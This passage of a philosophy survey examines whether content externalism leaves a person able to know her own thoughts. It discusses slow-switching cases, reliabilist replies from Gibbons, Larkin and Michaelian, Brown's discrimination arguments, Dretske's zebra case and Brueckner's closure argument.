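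Gibbons prefers this to Falvey and Owens's explanation, which is that the thinker's surroundings determine both what she thinks and what she believes she is thinking. Their explanation allows the surroundings to determine these separately, with different results. If Sally has both concepts, for instance, one factor might make her thought about water while another makes her believe she is thinking about twater. Gibbons rules this out by saying that the belief gets its content from the thought.

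Gibbons uses a story about two cousins to explain what determines the content of the original thought if Sally has both concepts. You have a cousin called Vinnie on each side of your family, and they look so alike that you have always taken them for one person. At dinner with your mother's relatives, the talk turns to your aunt Clara's wedding. You remember your cousin dancing there and say, "Vinnie sure can dance." Later, with your father's relatives, you remember the other Vinnie dancing at a party and say the same thing. Gibbons finds it clear that you were talking about a different man each time, even if your two memories felt identical. Who you were talking about depends on which memory led you to speak and who was in it.

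Sally's thoughts could work in the same way. A memory of a childhood swim could lead to a thought about water, and this morning's shower to a thought about twater. Her belief about each thought would get its content from that thought. Gibbons extends this to many of her past thoughts, but he allows that some thoughts will not be clearly about either cousin. You may believe that Vinnie is a lawyer partly because of something you heard about one cousin and partly because of something you heard about the other. If some of Sally's thoughts have similarly mixed origins, her beliefs about them can be no more definite than the thoughts themselves.

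The account also has a gap, because a thought can indirectly cause a belief that gets the thought's content wrong. A passing thought about water might make someone thirsty, and she might infer from her thirst that she had been thinking about lemonade. Gibbons needs to say which kinds of causing count, and he admits that he cannot. His claim that the contents always match depends on the answer. If the right kind of causing is just the kind that preserves content, then the contents match by definition whenever it occurs, but we would still need some reason to think that it occurs in Sally.

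His reason is that producing a correct belief about itself is part of what a conscious thought does. On this view, anyone who reflects on what conscious thoughts are can see that the process is reliable. So even if a reliable process yields knowledge only when the believer can know that it is reliable, we should still accept that we know the contents of our thoughts. This does not make us infallible about our minds, because we also form beliefs about ourselves in other ways, such as by applying a psychological theory, and those beliefs can easily be false.

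### Larkin: reliable, but not guaranteed

Burge believes that people with special authority about their thoughts cannot make *brute errors* about them, errors that do not reflect anything wrong with the person. Henry would make a brute error if he took a façade for a barn, since his eyes and mind are working properly. According to Burge, if Sally were wrong about a thought of this kind, something would have to be wrong with her. Larkin thinks compatibilists have relied too heavily on this claim and can do without it.

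Larkin argues that "rule out" has two senses in the discrimination argument. In one sense, a person rules something out by having evidence available to her that warrants believing it is false. In the other, she rules it out if her belief tracks the truth or comes from a reliable mechanism, whether or not she has such evidence. Larkin agrees that Sally cannot rule out the twater thought by evidence, but denies that she must do so to know what she is thinking. She does have to rule it out in the second sense, but Larkin thinks she can. So neither reading makes both premises true, and the argument seems sound only if we change the meaning of "rule out" halfway through.

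This diagnosis requires reliability, not infallibility. Larkin argues that the two ways philosophers have tried to secure infallibility are both unsatisfactory. Burge makes the thought part of the judgement about it. Sydney Shoemaker holds that believing that you believe something can simply be believing it, if you are also rational and have the necessary concepts. Larkin objects that it is scientifically more plausible that a thought *causes* our judgement about it, in which case the two are distinct and one could in principle occur without the other. *Externalism, Introspection, and Reliable Self-Knowledge* also argues against Burge and Shoemaker, because externalism itself rules out the necessary connections they describe.

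On the other approach, a state gets its content from whatever causes it. Larkin calls this the naive causal view and points out that it leaves no room for mistakes. If a decoy fooled you, your belief would be about decoys and so would be true. Larkin sees no good reason to make an exception for beliefs about thoughts. Gibbons, whom Larkin quotes, offers a reason, which is that a state can inherit content only from something that has content. A thought has content to pass on to your belief, but a decoy does not. Gibbons's account therefore does not imply that you are right about the decoy, though he still has to explain roundabout causes like the thirst.

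A fuel gauge is a better comparison for Larkin's own account. When the needle points to "empty", it indicates an empty tank even if it is stuck, because the gauge's job is to show how much fuel is left. Larkin suggests that we have an inner mechanism whose job is to provide information about certain thoughts, and that this job determines what our judgements about them mean. The mechanism could go wrong but is in fact reliable, and the true judgements it produces are knowledge.

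This gives Sally less protection than Burge or Gibbons would. Suppose the mechanism took a week to catch up whenever her "water" concept changed. On her timetable the concept changes twice in 25 months, so she would be wrong about her "water" thoughts for two weeks in about 108. Being right roughly 98% of the time would count as reliable by most standards, but during those two weeks she would be mistaken about her own present thoughts. The same mechanism would never make this kind of mistake in someone who stayed at home. On Larkin's view, whether the mechanism keeps up with her thoughts depends on how her mind works and does not follow from the concept of a judgement.

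Larkin nevertheless wants to explain why introspection seems so much more secure than sight. Larkin suggests that introspective judgements are practically incorrigible, meaning that it is never irrational for a person to stick to one. To doubt such a judgement rationally, the person would have to be aware of other beliefs of hers that conflict with it. She could only learn of those beliefs by introspection, and Larkin claims that it is never rational to doubt a judgement on the basis of the same faculty that produced it.

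That last claim seems too strong. People often correct a first glance with a second, using their eyes both times. Similarly, someone sure that she is thinking calmly about an exam might look again and find that her thoughts are about failing it. Larkin's argument also makes it hard to see how anyone could rationally doubt a judgement of *any* kind, since noticing conflicting evidence always involves some awareness of what one believes. The security of introspection may have more to do with how rarely we find our judgements about our present thoughts in conflict with anything else.

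### Does reliability make self-knowledge privileged?

Michaelian gives a similar reply, based on the assumption that if someone has a thought with a certain content and introspects, the thought will reliably cause her to believe that she has a thought with that content. If the traveller had been thinking about twater, he would probably have come to believe that he was. Michaelian concludes that introspection lets the traveller rule out the alternative, in what Larkin would call the reliability sense.

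The reply differs slightly for two kinds of reliabilist. Nozick's tracking theory also requires that the person would hold the belief if it were true. Because a reliable cause may occasionally fail, Michaelian says only that the traveller *probably* knows what he is thinking on this theory. For a process reliabilist, an occasional failure elsewhere does not matter, and the traveller's true belief is knowledge as long as nothing else has gone wrong. Fred Dretske's information-based account of knowledge also gives weight to how a belief depends on the facts.

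Process reliabilism then faces the generality problem again, because it has to say what the method is. Psychologists have found that people make many mistakes about their own minds, especially about why they act as they do. Suppose that in one day a man makes 50 judgements about the contents of his present thoughts, all of them true, and 50 about his motives, of which only 10 are true. If "introspection" covers all 100, then even his judgements about content come from a method that is right only 60% of the time, whereas if those judgements have a method of their own, it is right every time. Michaelian thinks the leading psychological theories of how we understand our own and other people's minds give us reason to divide up the methods in a way that makes introspection reliable. The reply to the discrimination argument therefore depends partly on psychology that could turn out to be wrong.

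Michaelian uses this basis to defend a modest kind of privileged access. When introspection is working properly, a person's beliefs about the contents of her present thoughts are justified, though not necessarily true. Some philosophers want a stronger kind. Brie Gertler holds that introspection must give a person better justification for these beliefs than anyone else could have, and objects that a purely causal account cannot provide it.

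Gertler's example involves Nick, an alcoholic, and Nora, a neuroscientist who sponsors him in Alcoholics Anonymous. Nora builds a device that scans Nick's brain. It causes her to believe that he is thinking about gin whenever he is, and prevents her from believing this at all other times. His thought causes her belief as reliably as it causes his own. If reliability is all that matters, her belief is as well justified as his. Gertler concludes that there must be more to self-knowledge than reliable causes.

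Michaelian accepts that reliabilism gives Nick no advantage over Nora, and gives up the stronger kind of privilege. Gertler prefers an account like Burge's, on which Nick's belief contains his thought about gin. She argues that Nora's belief cannot contain it, because no particular thought belongs to two people. Michaelian replies that this argument does not extend to the contents of thoughts. Nick and Nora can both think about gin, and Gertler gives no reason why the same content could not be part of both their beliefs.

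Nick and Nora still differ, however reliable her device is. If Nick judges that he is thinking about gin, he thereby thinks about gin, so no faulty mechanism could make that judgement false. Nora also thinks about gin when she judges that Nick is thinking about it, but her judgement does not make him think about it, and she could be wrong if her device broke down.

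## The birdwatcher and the look-alike bird: is reliability without discrimination enough?

Falvey and Owens, Gibbons and Larkin all defend Sally by pointing out that her beliefs about her thoughts are reliable. An incompatibilist can accept this and still deny that she knows what she is thinking, because she cannot tell a water thought from a twater thought. Jessica Brown is a compatibilist, but in *Anti-individualism and knowledge* (2004) she argues that pointing to reliability does not answer the discrimination argument. "Anti-individualism" is her name for content externalism.

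### The novice and the expert

A novice and an expert birdwatcher see a crow in good light, and both correctly believe that it is a crow. Rooks are common in the area, and the novice cannot tell a rook from a crow. As Bartholain presents Brown's example, we would say that the expert knows the bird is a crow and the novice does not. Suppose even the expert would mistake a certain rare bird for a crow, but that bird lives in a remote place she is unlikely to visit. She still knows she is looking at a crow, because the rare bird is not a relevant alternative.

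As with Henry, the reason the novice does not know may be that she cannot tell crows from rooks, or that she would have been wrong if a rook had landed there instead. Neither is true of the expert, so comparing the novice with the expert does not favour either explanation.

Sawyer, in a review of *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge*, reports that Brown makes this charge against the whole literature on reliability. The examples philosophers use to show that knowledge requires reliability support a discrimination requirement equally well. Brown therefore thinks that compatibilists need either a further argument that reliability is enough or a reason to believe that Sally can tell her thoughts apart, and that nobody has provided either.

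The philosopher Gareth Evans held that nobody can think about a thing without being able to distinguish it from all other things. Someone could use this idea to argue that Sally can tell her thoughts apart. Brown finds it implausible that thinking requires this ability, and Yi adds that having it would not help. The man who watches one flying saucer replace another can distinguish each saucer from everything else in view while he is looking at it, but he still cannot tell that his two thoughts have different contents.

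Brown's charge is also a problem for incompatibilists. If the bird examples support both requirements equally, they don't establish premise 1 of the discrimination argument, that a thinker must be able to tell her situation from every relevant alternative. At this point neither side has shown whether Sally knows what she is thinking.

Brown also questions whether beliefs like Sally's are reliable enough. In an example that Stubbs retells, Wendy has a phobia of wasps and often imagines that she hears one. This time there really is a wasp, and she thinks "That wasp is near". Some externalists hold that if there had been no wasp, she would have had no such thought, only the illusion of having one. Wendy forms two beliefs about her mind:

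- She is thinking that that wasp is near.
- She is having a genuine thought about a particular wasp, and not just an illusion of one.

She could easily have held the second belief falsely, but not the first, because without the wasp she could not have held the first at all. Brown argues that if knowledge requires a method that is also reliable about similar matters, Wendy's first belief is not knowledge either. Stubbs replies that this depends on whether the two beliefs are similar enough, since the first is about what her thought is and the second is only about whether she has one. This is the generality problem again, and Brown's argument needs a solution to it.

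### Brown's own reply

Brown accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument and denies that look-alike thoughts are normally relevant. Warfield said the same about people who have never left Earth. Bartholain calls this the "Don't-worry-strategy" and contrasts it with the "Even-if-strategy" of Burge and Gibbons. Sawyer points out that the first strategy has the advantage of working whether knowledge requires discrimination or only reliability.

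Brown goes further than Warfield by trying to explain why the alternatives are irrelevant. She starts with words that two communities use differently, such as "chicory". According to Stubbs, she argues that such a word causes trouble only for someone who moves between the communities and speaks competently in both without knowing that they define the word differently. If many people were in this position, Brown thinks, the communities would settle on a single meaning. Stubbs objects that they may do so for "chicory" one day but have not yet, so some travellers may be in this position now.

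For thoughts about substances, Brown appeals to a *recognitional capacity*. To think about water in the way externalists describe, a person must be able to recognise it, which means knowing that a new sample is the same stuff she has come across before. She could not know this if twater might easily have been in her glass. So if she can think about water in this way, twater could not easily have been there instead.

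On this view, Sally cannot recognise water, because twater might easily have been in her glass. It seems to follow that she expresses no thought at all when she says "water is wet", which Stubbs finds bizarre. One could say instead that she is thinking something like "the clear liquid I drank yesterday is wet", which would be the same thought on either planet. But then her surroundings would determine whether "water" stood for a description, which Stubbs also finds problematic.

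Brown gives a similar account of thoughts about particular things that are no longer in view. Suppose Nicola sees a cat called Tibby, who then runs off. On Brown's account, Nicola can go on thinking about Tibby only if she would recognise Tibby again, which requires that no look-alike could have reached the area where Tibby might now be. Stubbs imagines a look-alike, Kitty, who is just too far away to have got there, so Nicola can still think about Tibby. But Nicola could easily have seen Kitty instead, and she would then be having a different thought without noticing the difference. So someone can be able to have a thought even when a look-alike thought is relevant.

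Brown admits that her reply fails for some thoughts about things in view. Identical twins, Anja and Tanja, live near Sandra. Sandra sees Anja playing in the park and thinks "That child is happy". She could easily have seen Tanja instead, and her thought would then have been about Tanja. If premise 1 is true, Sandra does not know what she is thinking. Stubbs reports that Brown calls this exception "disappointing". The case is also a reason to doubt premise 1. It is hard to believe that a twin at home could prevent an ordinary person watching a child play from knowing her own thought.

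### Safe because she can tell, or safe anyway

Bartholain explains why someone might still hesitate to treat Sally like the expert. Each of them satisfies a condition of the same form:

- If the bird had been a rook, the expert would not have believed that it was a crow.
- If Sally had been thinking about twater, she would not have believed that she was thinking about water.

The expert satisfies hers because she can tell rooks from crows. Bartholain says Sally satisfies hers trivially, as does anyone who judges "I exist" or "I am here", which nobody can judge falsely.

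Following Brown, Bartholain suggests tests of whether a person can tell two of her mental states apart. Someone who can should be able to notice when one replaces the other, judge whether they are the same, and respond to them differently. Suppose we tell Sally that externalism is true and that her captors are about to move her, but not when her concept will change. If we asked her to press a button as soon as she began to use "water" for a new concept, she would do no better than chance.

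One might object that she does respond differently, because she fetches water when she wants water and twater when she wants twater. Bartholain replies that this would be at most a very specific ability, limited to situations where she is dealing with one of the liquids. If we asked her to clap whenever she had a water thought and jump whenever she had a twater thought, she would be guessing.

A belief that is only trivially safe may still be knowledge. Suppose a prisoner wakes in one of two identical dark cells and thinks "I am here". He cannot be wrong, and it would be odd to say that he doesn't know it. But he has no idea which cell he is in. An incompatibilist can say that Sally is in the same position. She knows that she is thinking whatever she is thinking, but this is not the same as knowing what it is.

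The comparison is not exact, however. The prisoner can think about the cell only as the place where he is, and he can infer very little from "I am here". When Sally judges that she is thinking that water is wet, she uses the same concept of water that she uses to think about rivers, ice and tea. She can also reason about what follows from her thought and whether she has good grounds for it.

### Rejecting the condition

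Sanford Goldberg raised three objections to Brown's claim that her reply is better than the traditional one based on Burge. He concluded from the nature of knowledge of one's own thoughts that knowledge *as such* does not require being able to tell things apart. On this view, a birdwatcher may still have to tell crows from rooks, but not every kind of knowledge requires such an ability.

An incompatibilist will object that this assumes people know their thoughts in the disputed cases. But premise 1 is also in dispute, and Brown's bird examples do not establish it. If we are more confident that Sandra knows what she is thinking than that knowledge always requires discrimination, we can reasonably give up the general requirement.

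Yi gives a more detailed argument, which relies on the point that nobody can misidentify a thing by calling it just "that". Someone who looks at a peach and thinks "That looks delicious" need not take it to be any particular peach. But a father who sees a girl in the distance win a race and shouts "That's my girl!" takes her to be his daughter, and he may be wrong.

Suppose that a man sees only one flying saucer, but an identical one could easily have been there instead. He judges, "I am thinking that that moves fast." His judgement is self-verifying, and he has not taken the saucer to be anything in particular. Yi adds that the man is an epistemologist who understands all this and so knows that his judgement cannot be wrong. He therefore knows what he is thinking, even though he could not have told his thought from a thought about the other saucer, so premise 1 is false.

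Yi considers an objection based on an example from Sydney Shoemaker. A salesman reaches for a shelf he can't see, feels a silk necktie and says "This one is red", believing it to be the red tie he put there earlier. He may be touching a different tie, so it seems people can misidentify what they call "this". Yi answers that the salesman intends to refer both to the tie he put there and to the tie he is touching. He may be wrong that they are the same tie, but he cannot fail to refer to the one he is touching, and the argument relies only on this second point.

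The saucer example closely resembles Sandra's, and Yi bases it on Brown's discussion of thoughts like hers. Brown accepts that such a thinker lacks knowledge because she cannot tell her thoughts apart, while Yi concludes that knowledge does not require this ability. Yi's conclusion is more natural, but making the man an epistemologist weakens the example. Sandra has probably never considered whether her judgements could be false, yet she seems to know what she is thinking.

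Yi extends the argument to Sally by supposing that she is an expert on Burge. She would then know that she cannot be wrong when she judges that she is thinking about water, whichever planet she is on. But "water" is not a bare "that", because Sally takes the liquid to be the one she has drunk all her life, much as the father takes the girl to be his daughter. Her judgement is protected from error only because it contains the thought, which is Burge's original point.

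### Basing a belief on the state itself

The judgement "I believe that water is wet" can be false, so Burge's point does not cover it. An account that does cover it comes from a debate about whether people who know something can always know that they know it. Das and Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle* starts from the idea that we usually find out what we believe by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you think about the weather rather than yourself.

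They describe this using a rule from the philosopher Alex Byrne: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. A person *follows* the rule if she applies it to something she knows, and *tries to follow* it if she applies it to something she merely believes. Even trying to follow it gives her a true belief about herself, because she can't apply the rule to *p* without believing *p*. If Sally applies it to her belief that water is wet, she correctly comes to believe that she believes water is wet.

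A similar rule for knowledge is riskier: if *p*, believe that you *know* that *p*. Suppose Mr Magoo is estimating the heights of trees, and whenever he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have judged the same of a tree up to 5 inches shorter. When he looks at a 100-inch tree, he can know that it is at least 95 inches tall. If the tree were 98 inches tall, he might still believe this, and he would be right. But he would not know it, because he could easily have believed the same of a 93-inch tree. If he then applied the rule, he would falsely believe that he knew.

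It seems to follow that Magoo's belief that he knows is unsafe even when the tree is 100 inches tall and he does know. Das and Salow reply that safety concerns only what a person could easily have believed *on the same basis*. Someone who sees a sheep in a field knows there is one there, even if an unreliable neighbour might easily have told her so falsely. She also knows, by inference from what she saw, that there is a sheep or a cow in the field. That belief is safe only if its basis is inference from something she *knew*, since otherwise an inference from the neighbour's false report would have the same basis. Das and Salow argue that Magoo's belief is likewise based on applying the rule to something he knew, so the situation with the 98-inch tree does not count, even though he could not tell it from his own.

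More generally, they hold that a person can base a belief about her mental state on the state itself, in which case "nothing substantive is required to make my belief safe". Bartholain notes that this would give even a switched thinker safe beliefs about her attitudes, which Burge's account does not provide. However, this view relies on a theory of what counts as the same basis, which Bartholain points out may be false.

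The case of Henry in the district of façades shows how much depends on that theory. If we describe the basis of his belief as "seeing a barn", he could not have formed a false belief on that basis, because someone looking at a façade does not see a barn. His belief would then be safe, so a lack of safety could not explain why many philosophers deny that he knows. Das and Salow are discussing inferences and need not describe Henry's belief in this way, but they have to explain why beliefs about one's own mind are different. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that a reliable belief is always knowledge.

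### Looking for a case that separates the two

The two sides disagree about whether Sally knows, so her case alone is unlikely to settle whether knowledge requires discrimination. A better test would be a belief about something other than one's own mind that is safe even though the believer cannot tell the alternatives apart. It would also have to be clear whether that belief is knowledge.

Such cases are hard to find. Suppose the relevant alternatives are the situations in N, those that could easily have come about, in which *p* is false. If a person fails the discrimination condition, she cannot tell at least one of these situations, *w*, from her own. Normally she would still believe *p* in *w*, using the same method, and would be wrong, so her actual belief is unsafe too. Her belief can be safe without discrimination only if she would *not* believe *p* in *w*, even though everything would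 seem the same to her. This can happen if the content of her belief depends on her surroundings.

McLaughlin and Tye proposed a different kind of case. In Stubbs's retelling, Dennis has heard that a wizard is turning people's brains into sawdust. He consults the entrails of a chicken and concludes from them that he still has a brain. He could not have believed this falsely, because without a brain he would believe nothing. But the entrails would have looked the same whether or not he had a brain, and he clearly does not know from them that he has one.

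Like Harry's daydreams about thinking, Dennis's case shows that an infallible belief may not be knowledge, but it doesn't show that discrimination is what he lacks. Das and Salow mention a stricter kind of safety, which requires that a person could not easily have formed a *relevantly similar* false belief on the same basis. They have in mind truths of mathematics, which nobody can believe falsely, even by guessing. Dennis's belief is not safe in this sense, because the entrails could easily have led him to believe something false about his liver. Sally's self-verifying judgement is safe, because the similar belief she could easily have formed, that she was thinking that twater is wet, would also have been true.

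Sandra's case is a better test if we ask what she knows about the child. She sees Anja laughing on a swing. Suppose Tanja could easily have been laughing there instead, while Anja was at home in tears. It would then have been false that Anja was happy, and Sandra could not have told that situation from the actual one. Surely Sandra knows that the child in front of her is happy, but the discrimination condition implies that she doesn't. Her belief that the child is happy is safe, because if Tanja had been on the swing, Sandra would have believed, correctly, that Tanja was happy.

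An incompatibilist might reply that Sandra does not know *which* child is happy, just as the prisoner does not know which cell he is in. That reply does not work in the following case. Last year a family chose between two identical puppies by tossing a coin. They named theirs Rex, and the other went to live abroad. Their daughter sees the dog on the sofa and believes that Rex is asleep. If the coin had landed the other way, the other dog would be on the sofa and she would call it "Rex". She could not tell that situation from her own, but she knows that Rex is asleep and which dog he is.

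| Belief | Could she easily have held it falsely? | Can she tell the alternative apart? | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novice's, that the bird is a crow | Yes | No | No |
| The expert's, that the bird is a crow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sandra's, that that child is happy | No | No | Yes |
| The daughter's, that Rex is asleep | No | No | Yes |
| Sally's, that she is thinking that water is wet | No | No | Disputed |

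If "Rex" simply means "our dog", the daughter would have had the same true belief either way. This reply does not help an incompatibilist, because her argument assumes externalism. The incompatibilist could say instead that the other puppy is irrelevant because the family tossed the coin a year ago. But Sally's captors would have had to move her months ago for her to be thinking about twater today, so the twater thought might be irrelevant too.

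Nobody has tested whether most people share these verdicts, and Bartholain notes that systematic research on how safety and discrimination relate has barely begun. If the verdicts are right, the discrimination condition does not hold for all knowledge, so incompatibilists cannot defend premise 1 by claiming that it does.

They could say, more weakly, that knowledge requires a belief's safety to depend at least partly on some ability to tell things apart. Sandra can tell a happy child from a sad one, and the daughter can tell a sleeping dog from one that is awake, so their beliefs are trivially safe only with regard to which child or dog they are about. Sally's belief might also meet this requirement. If Larkin is right that such beliefs come from a reliable inner mechanism, that mechanism would let her tell a thought about water from one about gin, though not from one about twater.

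## The zebra and the painted mule: must one know what one is not thinking?

If Sally knows that she is thinking about water, it seems she could work out that she is not thinking about twater. The American philosopher Anthony Brueckner built a version of the discrimination argument on this inference. It relies on closure, the principle that if we know one thing, and know that a second follows from it, we can know the second too. The best-known objection to closure predates the Twin Earth debate and uses the example of a visit to a zoo.

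### The animals in the pen

In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), Fred Dretske imagines a parent at the zoo who tells his son that the animals in front of them are zebras. The parent knows what zebras look like, and the sign on the pen reads "Zebras". Most of us would say that he knows what the animals are. But if they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly disguised, and Dretske asks whether the parent knows that too.

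Dretske thinks the father does not know that the animals aren't disguised mules. The stripes and the sign would look the same if they were, so neither is evidence against the disguise. The father has not examined the animals closely or asked the staff. He may find the idea of such a fraud silly, but Dretske distinguishes finding something implausible from knowing that it is false.

If Dretske is right, the father knows that the animals are zebras and that zebras are not disguised mules, but does not know that these animals are not disguised mules. Closure would then be false. Dretske considers only consequences that the person recognises, since someone can know some axioms without knowing a theorem that follows from them.

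Sceptics agree that the father cannot rule out the mules, and conclude that he does not know he is looking at zebras. The philosopher G. E. Moore reasoned in the opposite direction about such cases, starting from the ordinary knowledge and concluding that the sceptic's story is false. Dretske points out that both sides assume closure.

Dretske supports his view by comparing knowing with explaining. In his example, Brenda ordered no dessert because she was full. It follows that she did not order one and throw it at the waiter, but her being full does not explain that. It explains only why she went without dessert rather than eating some. Dretske suggests that knowledge, too, covers only a limited range of alternatives. He admits that arguing by analogy is weak.

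The tracking condition gives the same result, because the father's belief that the animals are zebras tracks the truth but his belief that they are not disguised mules does not. If the pen had not held zebras, it would probably have held antelopes or camels, and he would not have believed that they were zebras. But if the animals had been disguised mules, he would still have believed that they were not.

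Few philosophers have followed Dretske. It sounds very odd to say "I know that those are zebras, but for all I know they are painted mules." Vogel (1990), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, asks whether the zebra case counts against closure. One reason to doubt that it does is that, besides seeing the stripes and the sign, the father knows a good deal about how zoos operate. This may be enough for him to know that the animals are not painted mules.

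### Brueckner's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the closure version of the discrimination argument to papers that Brueckner published in 1990 and 1994. Applied to Sally, it goes like this:

1. If Sally knows from the armchair that she is thinking that water is wet, she can know from the armchair that she is not thinking that twater is wet instead.
2. She cannot know from the armchair that she is not thinking that twater is wet instead.

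**Conclusion.** She does not know from the armchair that she is thinking that water is wet.

The word "instead" is there because of Dierig's point that a person with both concepts might think both thoughts.

This version seems to have an advantage because it does not use the discrimination condition as a premise. The cases of Sandra and the twins gave us reason to doubt that condition, whereas most philosophers accept closure. The argument also seems to apply to people who have never left Earth, because neither premise mentions relevant alternatives. It has the same form as the familiar argument that nobody knows she has hands, because nobody knows that she is not a brain in a vat. Brueckner states the principle behind that argument in *Debating Self-Knowledge*, written with Ebbs: if I know that *P*, and know that some possibility is incompatible with *P*, then I know that this possibility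 is not actual.

The natural reason to accept premise 2, that Sally cannot know she is not thinking about twater, is that nothing would seem different to her if she were. But this supports premise 2 only if knowledge requires being able to tell the difference, which is the discrimination condition again. Anyone who gave up that condition because of Sandra needs some other reason to accept premise 2.

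### Giving up closure

Someone who agrees with Dretske can reject premise 1. Adam, who has never left Earth, would then know that he is thinking about water without knowing that he is not thinking about twater, just as the father knows that the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules.

Sawyer (2015), in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge and the McKinsey Paradox*, doubts that the examples carry over to introspection. She is discussing the incompatibilists' other main argument, about deducing facts from the armchair, but her objection applies here too. Closure might fail at the zoo because the father's visual experience supports one claim but is too weak to support the other. Knowledge of one's own thoughts does not seem to rest on such evidence, so we can point to nothing that supports "I am thinking about water" but is too weak to support "I am not thinking about twater."

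Even if Dretske is right about closure, his view does not help Sally. He holds only that somebody can know something without knowing that the *irrelevant* alternatives to it are false. If she knows that the wall is red, and its being white is a relevant alternative, she must know that it is not white. For Sally, whose captors toss a coin every month, the twater thought is a relevant alternative. So on Dretske's view, she knows that she is thinking about water only if she knows that she is not thinking about twater.

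### Knowing it cheaply

Another reply keeps closure and denies premise 2. Stine (1976) says that she knows the striped animal at the zoo is a zebra, although she has not looked for a paint can or tried paint remover on it. In an honest zoo, she need not consider whether the animal is disguised. She also holds that people know what they properly take for granted. On this view, the father knows that the animals are not painted mules precisely because that possibility is irrelevant. Adam likewise knows that he is not thinking about twater, even if he has never considered the possibility.

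This may seem too easy. We usually credit people with knowledge because they have found something out, and Adam has found out nothing about twater. But it is also hard to accept the alternative, that he knows what he is thinking but does not know something that obviously follows from it.

Sally cannot know as easily as Adam that she is not thinking the twater thought, because that thought is relevant for her. She might still know it in the way Gibbons suggests. Suppose she judges that she is thinking about water and infers that she is not thinking about some other, similar liquid. If her captors had moved her two years ago, she would have gone through the same steps, and her conclusion would still have been true. Her conclusion is therefore as safe as the belief she inferred it from. If safety is enough for knowledge, she can reason as Moore did, from what she is thinking to what she is not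 thinking. Brueckner reasons in the other direction. Closure links the two claims but does not settle whether Sally knows both or neither.

### A claim that Sally cannot frame

Closure applies to Sally only if she knows that one claim follows from the other. Suppose she is on Earth and, as on the replacement reading, has only the concept of water. She cannot think that she is not thinking about twater, so she cannot know that this follows from anything, and premise 1 has no support. A small child at the zoo who has never heard of mules is in a similar position. She cannot know that the animal is not a disguised mule, but that is no reason to deny that she knows it is a zebra.

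On the addition reading, Sally has both concepts but uses the word "water" for each. To put the inference into words, she would have to say "I am thinking that water is wet, so I am not thinking that water is wet instead," which would sound like nonsense to her. Having both concepts does not help her see that one claim follows from the other, because she does not realise that she has two concepts.

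An incompatibilist could give Sally a description, such as "the liquid that looks like water but is different". She can then frame a claim about what she is not thinking. But that claim would be true on either planet, so it is hard to see why she could not know it. Premise 1 is therefore doubtful if she cannot frame the claim, and premise 2 is doubtful if she frames it this way.

This reply works only against Brueckner's version, because the discrimination condition does not require a thinker to have any beliefs about the alternatives.

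Gary Ebbs, Brueckner's co-author and opponent, questions whether someone can raise the doubt about herself. To ask whether her words express the thoughts she thinks they do, she must assume that she can use those words competently. According to Ebbs, this competence requires some beliefs about the world. In a paper of his own, he gives the example of a speaker who applies "apple" only to points of light in the night sky. Nobody would credit this speaker with using the English word. Ebbs argues that once a thinker presupposes enough to be competent, she cannot make sense of the suggestion that she might be expressing some other thought.

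Brueckner replies that the doubter could know she had given a sound argument for the doubt without knowing which thoughts its sentences expressed. Ebbs answers that this assumes she is not in a strange world where those sentences express an unsound argument, and that by Brueckner's standards she could not know this by reflection alone. Ebbs may be right that nobody can coherently doubt her own words in this way. But we can describe Sally's predicament without doubting our own words, and ask whether *she* knows what she is thinking.

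### Keeping track of the alternatives

We can also say that the range of alternatives changes in the course of the inference. Bradley (2014), in *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems*, calls for writing the alternatives down. Let K(*x* | *y*) mean that someone knows *x* by eliminating the alternatives *y*, and consider three possibilities:

- *p*: Oscar is on Earth, thinking about water.
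- *q*: Oscar is on Earth, thinking about wine.
- *r*: Oscar is on Twin Earth, thinking about twater.

Bradley's example is the inference from Oscar's knowing that he is thinking about water to his knowing, still from the armchair, that water exists. Water exists in both *p* and *q*, so the inference has this form:

K(*p* | *q*), therefore K(*p* or *q* | *r*)

The inference is invalid. Oscar can tell that he is not thinking about wine, but this does not enable him to rule out Twin Earth. The conclusion requires him to eliminate a different alternative, even though "*p* or *q*" is easier to satisfy than *p*.

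Bradley argues that the same mistake explains a puzzle about perception. A woman sees that a table looks red and comes to know that it is red. She concludes from these two facts that her eyesight was accurate on this occasion. It seems absurd that she could check her eyesight just by using it. She only had to rule out that the table was white and looked white to know that it was red and looked red, but she would have to rule out that it was white and looked red to know that her eyesight was accurate.

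Brueckner's premise 1 may involve a similar shift. Adam knows that he is thinking about water by excluding gin and wine, and the premise then requires him to exclude twater. Bradley does not say what makes an alternative relevant. As he sets out the dispute, sceptics think twater is always relevant, followers of Moore think it never is, and others think it varies. He notes, however, that slow switching can make twater relevant from the start. Sally then has to exclude it even to know that she is thinking about water, and the relevant alternatives do not shift between the two claims, so Bradley's reply, like Warfield's, protects Adam but not Sally.

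In *Contrastive Self-Knowledge*, Sawyer (2014) extends the contrastive view of knowledge from perception to our own minds. On this view, to know something is always to know that *p* *rather than* that *q*, where *q* stands for a set of contrasting propositions. A farmer looking across her field may know that there is a rabbit there rather than a dog, but not that there is a rabbit there rather than a cleverly disguised mechanical rabbit.

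One of Sawyer's reasons for extending the view is that "know" seems to mean the same thing whether we are talking about rabbits or beliefs. Another is that we often find out what we believe by looking at the world. To answer whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider whether there will be one. If knowledge of the world is contrastive, knowledge of beliefs we discover this way should be too. She also argues, in *Contrastivism and Anti-Individualism Part II* (2015), that a contrastive theory of self-knowledge is inconsistent with internalism about the mind.

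The view suggests that Sally knows that she is thinking about water rather than gin, but not that she is thinking about water rather than twater. The question "Does she know what she is thinking?" would then be incomplete, and compatibilists and incompatibilists would be correctly answering different completed versions of it. The view would not require giving up closure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Sawyer's account upholds.

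Sawyer herself uses the contrastive view against the argument about deducing facts from the armchair. She thinks that Burge and others had already explained how we can know our own thoughts if externalism is true. Gibbons would reject half of the contrastive verdict. He could say that Sally does know she is thinking about water *rather than twater*, because if she had been thinking about twater, she would have believed that she was. Making the contrast explicit does not settle whether a thinker must notice the difference, or whether it is enough that her belief would have been different.

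### One bit of information

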